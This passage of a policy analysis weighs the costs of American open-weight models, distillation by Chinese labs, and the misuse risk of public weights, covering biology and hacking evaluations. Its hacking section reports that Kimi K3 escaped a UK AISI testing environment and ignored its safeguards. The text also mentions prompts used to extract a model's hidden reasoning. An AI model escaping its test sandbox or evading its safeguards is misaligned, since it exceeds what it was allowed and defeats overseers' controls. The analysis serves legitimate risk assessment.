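The Department of Energy also runs a US Open Models Initiative as part of its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. The department has invited outside organisations to contribute scientific data for pretraining future models and to fine-tune its Genesis-Science-1 model for particular fields. Planned uses include laboratory assistants and fast substitutes for physical simulations. This could help American science a good deal, but it isn't intended for companies that want to replace Qwen in customer service.

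### Whether buyers would switch

If an American developer published a model better than K3, it might gain few users, because people may choose Chinese models more for their price and licence than for their capability. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, the China researcher Kyle Chan estimates that these models offer something like 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. On this view, their users have already decided not to pay for the extra capability that a better American model would offer.

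Lambert and Brand take nearly the opposite view of open models. They think users choose the best one by default, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. The timing is consistent with this, since Chinese models took the performance lead in late 2024 and the download lead about eight months later. But Chinese developers were also releasing models in more sizes and under simpler licences, so the timing doesn't show that performance caused the lead in downloads.

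American models already provide some evidence. Nemotron 3 Super scored between 17 and 19 in its first two weeks on the relative download measure described earlier, close to gpt-oss-120b's 20 after six months. Both models are far less capable than K3, and they attracted users partly because they faced weak competition. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads. The next most downloaded model with 100 to 250 billion parameters, a Mistral model from 2024, had 6.1 million.

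These views can be reconciled if buyers look for the best model they can afford to run. Someone with a single server compares models that fit on it, which rules out K3. An American developer can win that buyer with the best model of that size, which may be far less capable than the best open models.

An American open model can also compete on price without being more capable. Hosts' prices tend towards the cost of computation, which depends heavily on how many parameters are active for each token. gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters and K3 has 104 billion, so K3 needs roughly 20 times as much computation per token. An efficient American model could undercut Chinese ones on every task it does well enough.

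Licences probably matter less than price or quality. Llama led the world in 2024 under a licence that Lambert calls restrictive, although a permissive licence removes one reason for a cautious company to reject a model. The range of sizes seems to matter more. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

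The objection is therefore right about many buyers but not all. Developers who use open models for difficult programming work seem to choose the best one available, so a model that surpassed the others would attract them for as long as it stayed ahead. An American developer that wanted most of the market would do better to publish good models at many sizes and keep them cheap to run.

### What catching up would cost

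In his essay, Lambert recommends that the United States maintain at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips for training open models, though elsewhere in it he calls for several clusters of that size. The ATOM Project, the campaign's website, calls for multiple laboratories. Lambert argues against spreading the same chips across many small projects, because no single project could then train a leading model. He expects each effort to need 50 to a few hundred people, and he wanted the first models within 6 to 12 months.

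He said access to 10,000 state-of-the-art chips would cost at least $100 million, in an August 2025 Washington Post article quoted by Slashdot. That is $10,000 per chip, well below the purchase price of a leading chip, so the figure makes more sense as rent. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated V3's training cost. At that rate, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

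The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If Nvidia H100 chips ran at about 40% of their rated peak, each would complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 10,000 of them would finish such a run in about 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

| What the money buys | Time on 10,000 chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of DeepSeek V3 | 12 days | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
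| Final run as large as the biggest Chinese ones | 58 days | 13.9 million | $28 million |
| One laboratory's chips for a year | 1 year | 87.6 million | $175 million |
| Five laboratories' chips for a year | 1 year each | 438 million | $876 million |

The first row is the source of the claim that DeepSeek built its model for about $5 million. Lambert calls the figure misleading, and the table suggests why. The final run occupies the chips for only a few weeks, and a laboratory spends most of its year on experiments, failed runs and smaller models. The last two rows are better guides to the cost of a serious effort, though they leave out salaries and data. Chip rents also change, and at $4 per chip-hour every figure in the last column would double.

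Small teams can do some of this for less. Arcee says it spent about $20 million on Trinity Large, including salaries. This shows that an American startup can train a fairly large model cheaply, but not that it can match the open frontier for that price.

Leading open models have also grown. In August 2025 Lambert thought that one needed 200 billion to 600 billion parameters or more, and K3 has more than four times the upper figure. Better training methods may offset some of that growth, as Z.ai claims they do in its much smaller GLM-5.4. Even so, a laboratory that wants to keep up in 2027 will probably need at least 10,000 chips of the 2025 generation.

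OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each already have a model at least as good as K3, so they could match it by releasing that model's weights. This would probably be the quickest way for the United States to catch up in open models, but the companies have little reason to do it.

### Who would pay

By the standards of the AI industry, $876 million a year is not much money. Split equally among the 235 signatories of the July letter, it would be about $3.7 million each. Many are startups that could not afford that, but Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could each pay the whole sum. It would be harder to get companies to contribute, because each would prefer that others pay.

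Nvidia, which profits when people run free models, already helps pay for American open models. It trains Nemotron, supports Ai2 and has invested in Reflection. Much of the supply of American open models therefore depends on what one company thinks is in its interest. Nvidia may also be a politically awkward partner for a while. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate its leadership once they take control in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

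Venture investors can fund open models for a few years, but they expect a return. A startup that catches up with the leaders will face the same pressure as other developers to stop releasing its weights. Income from hosting, support and custom versions may satisfy investors, but if it doesn't, the result will be another closed model.

That leaves philanthropy and the government. Public money makes the most sense for fully open models, since researchers can't pay much for them and no company captures most of the benefit. The $152 million OMAI commitment, which covers several years, would rent 10,000 chips for about ten months at $2 an hour each. Lambert thinks the federal National AI Research Resource is valuable but spreads its resources too widely to produce a leading model. A larger subsidy for one or two laboratories could work if the contract required them to publish the weights, data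 and code. A subsidy for a general-purpose model that only equals a free Chinese one would be harder to justify, and the case would depend on how much the government values the insurance.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill in Congress avoids most of these choices. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) lists as H.R. 10152. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models, work with American companies and startups, and develop policies to help these models compete at home and abroad.

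The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover risks to personal and business data, supply chains, accuracy and censorship, safeguards against misuse, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department would publish the results and compare these models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

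Evans' office mentions no money for training models or renting chips. The bill is meant to increase demand for American open models, but Commerce Department promotion can't get companies to adopt an American equivalent of K3 until someone publishes one.

Buyers would still learn more from the public comparisons than from the disclosure rule the administration has discussed, and Congress would get a regular official measure of how far American open models trail Chinese ones. If the gap were small at the model sizes most businesses use, the case for a crash programme would be weaker.

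The bill covers models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, and it excludes those from adversary countries or entities they control. Evans' summary does not make clear whether a version of Qwen that an American company fine-tunes and publishes would qualify. Including such models could lead the government to promote models with flaws carried over from Chinese weights, while excluding them would mean that many American developers have to choose a different base model or go without the department's help.

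A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after Evans introduced it, and sent it to the full committee. To become law in this Congress, it would need to pass that committee, the House and the Senate before the session ends in January 2027. Eleven AI bills from a separate bipartisan package cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Evans' bill does not pass in time, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

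## What an American release gives to Chinese developers

If an American company publishes an equivalent of Kimi K3, developers in Beijing can download it as easily as developers in Colorado. Opponents of open releases see this as giving American AI to a rival for free. How much a Chinese developer gains depends on how good its own models are and how much it already gets from querying closed American models.

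### What comes with the weights

A developer that downloads a strong model can fine-tune it or train it further on new data, skipping the most expensive part of building its own. It also sees the model's architecture, which is the design of its neural network. Finding a design that works at full scale takes many costly experiments, and a rival can copy the result without repeating them. The training data and recipe stay private unless the model is fully open.

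The developer can also use the model to train another model by distillation. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Closed services usually return only the chosen token, perhaps with a few of the probabilities, and many hide the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Anyone with the weights can record all the probabilities and reasoning, for as many prompts as their chips can handle, without the original developer finding out.

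### When a release transfers capability

None of this helps a rival that already has something as good. Let P be the capability of the best model that any Chinese developer has, including unreleased ones. P is at least as high as C, the best Chinese open-weight model, and may be higher. An American release of capability A gives the leading Chinese developer a better model only if

A > P.

An American release transfers something to Chinese developers if it beats the best Chinese model in at least one respect that matters, such as finding software flaws or needing less computing power for the same result. Checking this "transfer condition" requires comparing the models field by field.

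An American open-weight model that only matches the best Chinese release can't give Chinese developers more overall capability than they already have, because their best internal models are at least as capable as the ones they release. It could still be better in a single field or have a more efficient design. An American model that exceeds the best Chinese release may or may not give them more overall capability, depending on how capable their internal models are, which outsiders can't observe.

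Suppose, with invented numbers on Epoch's index, that C is 152 and P is 155. An American model at 154 would raise the open frontier by two points, which would help every Chinese developer except the company that owns the private model. A model at 159 would be four points better than anything in China. If Chinese developers improve by about 15 points a year, they would have needed a little over three months to reach that level themselves (4 ÷ 15 × 12 = 3.2). The release would therefore give them a head start, and its length would depend on how far the released model is ahead of P. Publishing the weights of the best closed American model would give the largest head start, perhaps six months on the estimates discussed earlier, or less if P is well above C.

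The gap between the best Chinese models available for download and the best ones kept private may also be growing. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship model, and Beijing's draft controls could lead other companies to withhold theirs. An American release that looks far ahead of the best Chinese download might then be only slightly ahead of Alibaba's private models, though it would still help smaller companies and universities that have no access to Alibaba's weights.

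### Llama in China

Chinese developers made early use of Meta's Llama. The Beijing startup 01.AI adopted Llama's architecture for its Yi models in 2023, though it said it had trained the weights from scratch. In early 2025, DeepSeek built some of its small R1 models on Llama and others on Alibaba's Qwen, so by then it could have done without an American model.

Military use caused more alarm. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems.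 Because anyone abroad can download published weights, requiring a licence to export them could in effect prohibit open releases.

Just Security argues that the military researchers' use of Llama was no threat, because the model dated from early 2023 and China had since produced models that matched or beat some American ones. This applies the transfer condition, but possibly at the wrong date. According to the article, the researchers used Llama in 2023, when it was new and Chinese alternatives were weaker, so the release probably did help them. By late 2024, Llama could not be recalled. A ban would have applied only to later American models, which China needed less as its own improved. The best argument for the ENFORCE Act was that some future American release might be well ahead of P, and the Llama episode provides little evidence about that either way.

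Military researchers had other sources too. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling the world's leading models. Some of the papers cover ways to avoid detection. Researchers affiliated with the PLA, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of that work.

### What leaks from closed models

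In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot, which accounted for about 3.4 million exchanges, later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

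In June, Anthropic told senators about a bigger case. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account each day. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, which may help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop.

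The company making these attributions competes with the firms it accuses, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. All three companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The White House calls it theft of intellectual property, but that is disputed.

The White House's charge against K3 is less well supported. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, saying the company had built an internal platform to do so and had switched between access methods to avoid detection. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

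Xian's timeline omits the period when Fable 5 was available before export controls took it offline on 12 June, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* shows. Moonshot could also have added Fable's outputs late in training, after the long first stage, and MiniMax's quick switch shows how fast a company with a working operation can start collecting outputs from a new model. The dates rule out Fable as the foundation of K3, but Moonshot could still have made some use of it.

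Direct evidence about K3's training data is mixed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that the data included outputs from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5, according to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi thinks much of the distilled material probably came from Fable, but that distillation comes nowhere near fully explaining K3's performance. K3's size explains many of its gains, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. Users also posted screenshots in which K3 called itself Claude, but these are weak evidence because Claude's outputs are common online and a model can pick up the name from ordinary web text.

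In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also described intermediaries that disguise where requests come from, and prompts that trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

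The advisory's details are strong evidence that large-scale distillation happens, but much weaker evidence that it is the core of Chinese development, because the number of tokens a company collected doesn't show how much its model improved.

### How much of the American lead distillation removes

Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories' published research contains real innovations. Nathan Lambert, of the ATOM Project, thinks distillation mostly passes on a model's style. In Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* he argues that performance like Fable's requires reinforcement learning, which involves so many attempts that running them through another company's paid service would be too slow and expensive. He says that if distillation were enough, everyone could have made a K3.

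Lambert's view applies better to companies that collect ordinary answers than to those that extract reasoning. A worked solution to a hard problem teaches a model more than style, and Anthropic and the federal agencies both say Chinese companies sought such solutions.

America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues the opposite. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and the paper argues that a cycle of distillation and release explains such a steady gap better than independent innovation does. It suggests that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. But the gap would also be steady if Chinese developers took a few months to absorb published research, or if computing power grew at similar rates in both countries.

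The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of how much of the American lead distillation erases. Nobody can measure this directly, because it requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been without distillation. If the observed lead is six months and distillation removes a share s of the lead, the lead without distillation would be 6 ÷ (1 − s) months. That is eight months if s is a quarter, 12 if it is half and 24 if it is three quarters. A moderate change in s can therefore greatly change the estimate of what the United States is losing.

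Better evidence may come from American companies' defences against distillation. In April Kratsios predicted that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as these companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on those defences, is consistent with his prediction. But Washington tightened its chip rules the same autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure slowed Chinese developers.

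### What an open release adds to the leak

Covert users of a closed model and people who download an open one get different things.

| | Covert use of a closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to train on | millions, until the provider closes the accounts | as many as the user's chips can produce |
| Hidden reasoning | some, through tricks | all of it |
| Token probabilities | few or none | all of them |
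| Architecture | no | yes |
| Weights to build on | no | yes |
| Capability of the model | close to the best in the world | whatever the developer chose to publish |

The last row matters most for an American release that matches K3. A Chinese company that can already query Claude has little use for a weaker teacher model, and it can build on K3 if it wants a base model. The release would therefore give Chinese developers almost nothing they don't already have, apart from any new ideas in its design.

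An open American model would benefit Chinese developers mainly by giving them access that nobody can cut off. It would save them little money. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba returned 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, which would cost about $860,000 at K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. A company of Alibaba's size could easily afford five times that.

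An American model that exceeds China's open models but is weaker than the best closed ones gives Chinese developers a better base to build on. Its outputs are most useful as training data for developers that can't run thousands of disguised accounts to distill closed models, such as university groups and small companies. Publishing the weights of the strongest closed model would give Chinese developers the model itself, which is far more than the partial imitation they get through distillation. "They already steal it" is therefore a reasonable argument for releasing a model that matches China's open models, but a poor one for publishing a model like Fable 5.

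An American release that exceeded K3 would help Chinese developers more if the crackdown on distillation succeeded. If they lost access to Claude and GPT, they would train their models on the outputs of the best open model instead, so the release would undo part of the crackdown. Companies can close a suspected distiller's accounts, or secretly alter the outputs it receives, as the September advisory recommends, but neither works on a model that runs on someone else's computer. A government that spent heavily to stop distillation while subsidising releases that exceeded K3 would be working against itself. A release that only matched K3 would not cause this problem, because Chinese developers can already train on K3's outputs.

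### Weights do not supply chips

In the July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argues that chips are the main limit on China's AI development. He starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing and data. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation partly gets around the shortage because it needs much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

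He was writing about Chinese models, and his argument applies only partly to American ones. Downloading published weights does replace the chips needed to train that one model, because someone else has already done the computing. An American open model trained with 10²⁶ operations would give Chinese developers the results of five times as much computing as their largest training run so far. On the assumptions used earlier, that much computing would take 10,000 H100 chips about 290 days.

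An American release doesn't help Chinese developers move beyond the released model, though. They still need chips to serve customers, as Moonshot found when it launched K3, and to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and, above all, train a larger successor. A Chinese company with the same weights but fewer chips than its American rivals could match the released model but would struggle to overtake rivals that had kept improving. This supports Amodei's view that chip controls matter more than rules about weights. Releasing a model better than China's own could still do harm, because a gain of a few months could matter for a military or cyber capability.

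A better design could have a longer effect, because a developer could use it in every later model. If a published architecture reached the same result with 20% less computing, adopting it could help a developer as much as having 25% more chips (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). This is another reason to examine an open model's design as well as its test scores before concluding that its release transfers nothing.

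Chinese developers can also get around chip controls. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used similar hardware in Thailand, according to Hamit. Moonshot has not said what hardware it trained K3 on, though it is a partner of Huawei, Fortune (2026) reports. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, agrees that computing power is the deciding factor and that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American producers can. But she expects restrictions to give the United States only a handful of years before China develops its own advanced chip industry. If she is right, chips will eventually stop limiting Chinese developers, who will probably also need American weights less by then.

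### What Americans learn from Chinese releases

American developers have been learning from Chinese weights too. LMSYS (2026), whose SGLang software runs open models, describes several unconventional features of Moonshot's K3. Standard attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, needs computing that grows with the square of the text's length. K3 uses a linear form in 69 of its 93 layers, so the computing for attention in those layers grows only in proportion to the length. K3's experts also work on a compressed version of the data. Moonshot's previous model had neither feature. Any American company can now study how both perform at 2.8 trillion parameters without paying to train a model of that size.

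The American startup Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi, a Chinese model, to make Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, an investment firm with interests in AI, points out that this was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs. If Chinese developers distilled American models, as alleged, some American knowledge reaches American startups through Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute adds that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models.

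The transfer condition also applies to Chinese releases. K3 gives OpenAI and Anthropic no general capability that they lack, though they may find its design useful. It gives American open-weight developers a great deal, because C is well above U.

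## Misuse risk when capable weights are public

Criminals, terrorists and hostile intelligence services can obtain published weights as easily as American startups or Chinese laboratories can. A company that keeps its weights private can look for such users and cut them off. When Anthropic found in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

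### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its means of preventing misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer can ask download sites to stop distributing the model but can't revoke existing copies, which users can pass on. The developer also doesn't see what people ask the model to do, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

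Companies that host models for others still have some control over misuse, because they know which models their customers run and could filter requests or close accounts. This matters for Kimi K3, because few attackers own 64 accelerators. But an attacker can rent general-purpose computing and load the weights onto it, and the protection weakens as developers make smaller models with similar abilities.

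A mistaken release does more harm when the weights are public, because nobody can recall them. If OpenAI discovers after six months that one of its closed models is dangerously good at something, it can restrict the model and the harm lasts about six months. With published weights, the harm continues until defences improve or attackers move on to something better. A developer also has to judge what the model can do both at release and later, since people can fine-tune it and give it better tools for years.

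### Marginal risk

A release may still do no harm, because attackers may already have something as good. Kapoor and colleagues therefore look at marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technologies such as web search. For a single release, it can be written as

marginal risk = E(harm with the release) − E(harm without it),

where E means the expected value. Both terms take account of the tools that attackers already have and the defences already in place.

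Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to break into small companies' networks 1,000 times a year. They succeed 10% of the time and do $200,000 of damage each time, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. A new open-weight model then makes attacks easier to attempt and more likely to succeed.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Expected harm per year | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
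| No release | 1,000 | 10% | $20 million | |
| Exceeding release, defences unchanged | 1,100 | 12% | $26.4 million | $6.4 million |
| Exceeding release, defenders use it too | 1,100 | 9% | $19.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| Matching release, defences unchanged | 1,100 | 12% | $26.4 million | 0 |

The matching release has no marginal risk because criminals already had an equivalent model, which had already raised the harm to $26.4 million.

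It is hard to estimate how much harm would occur without the American release, because another developer may soon offer the same capability. If a Chinese company would have published an equivalent model three months later, the American release adds three months of harm, or $1.6 million. If Beijing's export controls would have held the Chinese model back for two years, the American release adds $12.8 million in harm. The same American release therefore becomes riskier as Chinese developers publish less.

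Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for properly assessing misuse risk. The assessor identifies the attackers and their methods, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete.

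"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a February 2024 paper, assessed the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, in two cases. It judged that risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences were weak. On software, the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Both points need to be checked again in 2026.

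### Many small steps

A developer who considers only marginal risk compares each new model with the best one already available. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to expected harm. Ten releases in a row could each comply with the rule and together raise expected harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Twenty could raise it to about 2.65 times its original level.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any single clear jump. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a "moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

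If every developer released only models that matched the best existing open model, the open frontier would not advance and the risks would not accumulate in this way. But tests are too imprecise to ensure this. If scores are uncertain by three points either way, a model that is two points better than the last one looks like a tie, and five such releases would raise the frontier by ten points.

A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop this drift, but once somebody had published a model above the limit, it would also block an American equivalent that added no harm. It therefore makes sense to consider both absolute and marginal risk, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance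 what open models could do in biology.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

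The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model on OpenAI's four biology tests, but it beat o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on only one of them, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. It scored below o3 on every hacking test and could not complete any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking. Another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

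OpenAI altered only its own model, so the study probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was compared with other open models. But the researchers may have missed some of what a determined attacker could get out of it, because they had little specialised training data, used simple tools, and relied mostly on harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI also set the thresholds and made the final decision.

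The study is still a useful example of what to test, since an attacker would modify the published version. Its conclusions apply to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Biology

High scores on biology tests don't show that a model can help an untrained person do anything dangerous in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in summer 2025, of whether models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but not language models, while the other 77 could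 also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

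Mid-2025 models did not make novices competent virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. It also tested novices working alone, and AI might help a trained biologist or a team in different ways.

The trial used closed models, and by mid-2026 the best open-weight models had overtaken them in general capability, so its results are a poor guide to how much K3 would help a novice. Measuring that would require a new, preferably larger trial with newer models.

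Public evidence is weakest in biology, where a single misuse could kill the most people, and government tests don't fill this gap. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions, it scored only compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model could score well by giving long, confident answers that were wrong. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking, and neither institute appears to have published a biology test of the model.

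### Hacking

There is much more evidence about hacking, and it is more worrying. On the Chrome test described earlier, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

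These results may overstate what K3 could do against a company with active defenders. In July, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* concluded that China's open models did not appear capable enough to do much damage yet, but an attack in October makes that conclusion harder to believe.

CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the attacks took place over 11 days, and the targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 US-based organisations. The group used an AI agent framework that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model and took instructions from a human operator. The agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a human hacker typically issues up to 40.

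CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers had compromised about 140 of the targets, a figure that includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Its own report confirms what the attackers did inside nine organisations. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that such tools allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously".

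It is less clear that open weights made the difference. Neither account explains whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for its online service. Downloading is plausible because, as Ding and Anderson note, hackers like models they can run and configure themselves. But if the group used the paid service, it could have done the same with a closed model from any company that didn't police its users. A group with links to a government might also have obtained a capable model without a public release. Ordinary criminals have fewer alternatives, so published weights probably matter more to them.

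The campaign shows that attackers can do a lot with models that trail the frontier. If agents can quickly try many simpler routes against many organisations, an attacker may not need the most serious kind of attack on Chrome, which K3 never managed. Capability scores on the hardest tasks can therefore be a poor guide to total harm.

### Leaving dangerous abilities out of the model

If users can remove a model's refusals, one response is to keep it from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried this to a limited extent with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biological knowledge and using about half as much text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests and was trained without this reduction in biology data. With refusals removed from both, they also performed about equally well on biology.

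Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might also gain little by training the model on more biology text. The comparison between the two models is rough because they differ in other ways. Halving the data is also much milder than removing it, so more thorough filtering may work better. In the title of a 2025 paper that Wallace and colleagues cite, Kyle O'Brien and others claim that filtering builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models.

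Filtering is probably better at removing specialised knowledge than general skills, and a model with web access can still look up some of what it never learned. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. A developer that fixes these problems to make a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even if the training data contains nothing about cyberattacks. This is a reason for caution about the newest Chinese models, even though their developers have cut back the models' offensive abilities.

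Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied another possibility, modular training, which generally means confining certain knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out. Amodei calls it promising in his July statement on Anthropic's website but gives no results. If it works, a developer could offer the complete model to vetted scientists and publish a version without that part. The main difficulty is that dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge, so some dangerous knowledge may remain in the published version.

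Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from trained models and to make models harder to alter. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge criticism that these techniques either weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them, but think it is too early to dismiss the techniques.

None of these methods can change K3, which people have already downloaded. They could still help an American developer publish a model that beats K3 at ordinary work but not at hacking or biology. The gpt-oss result suggests that separating these abilities will be hard, so the developer would have to test whether it had succeeded rather than infer it from the training data.

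### Whether open weights help defenders

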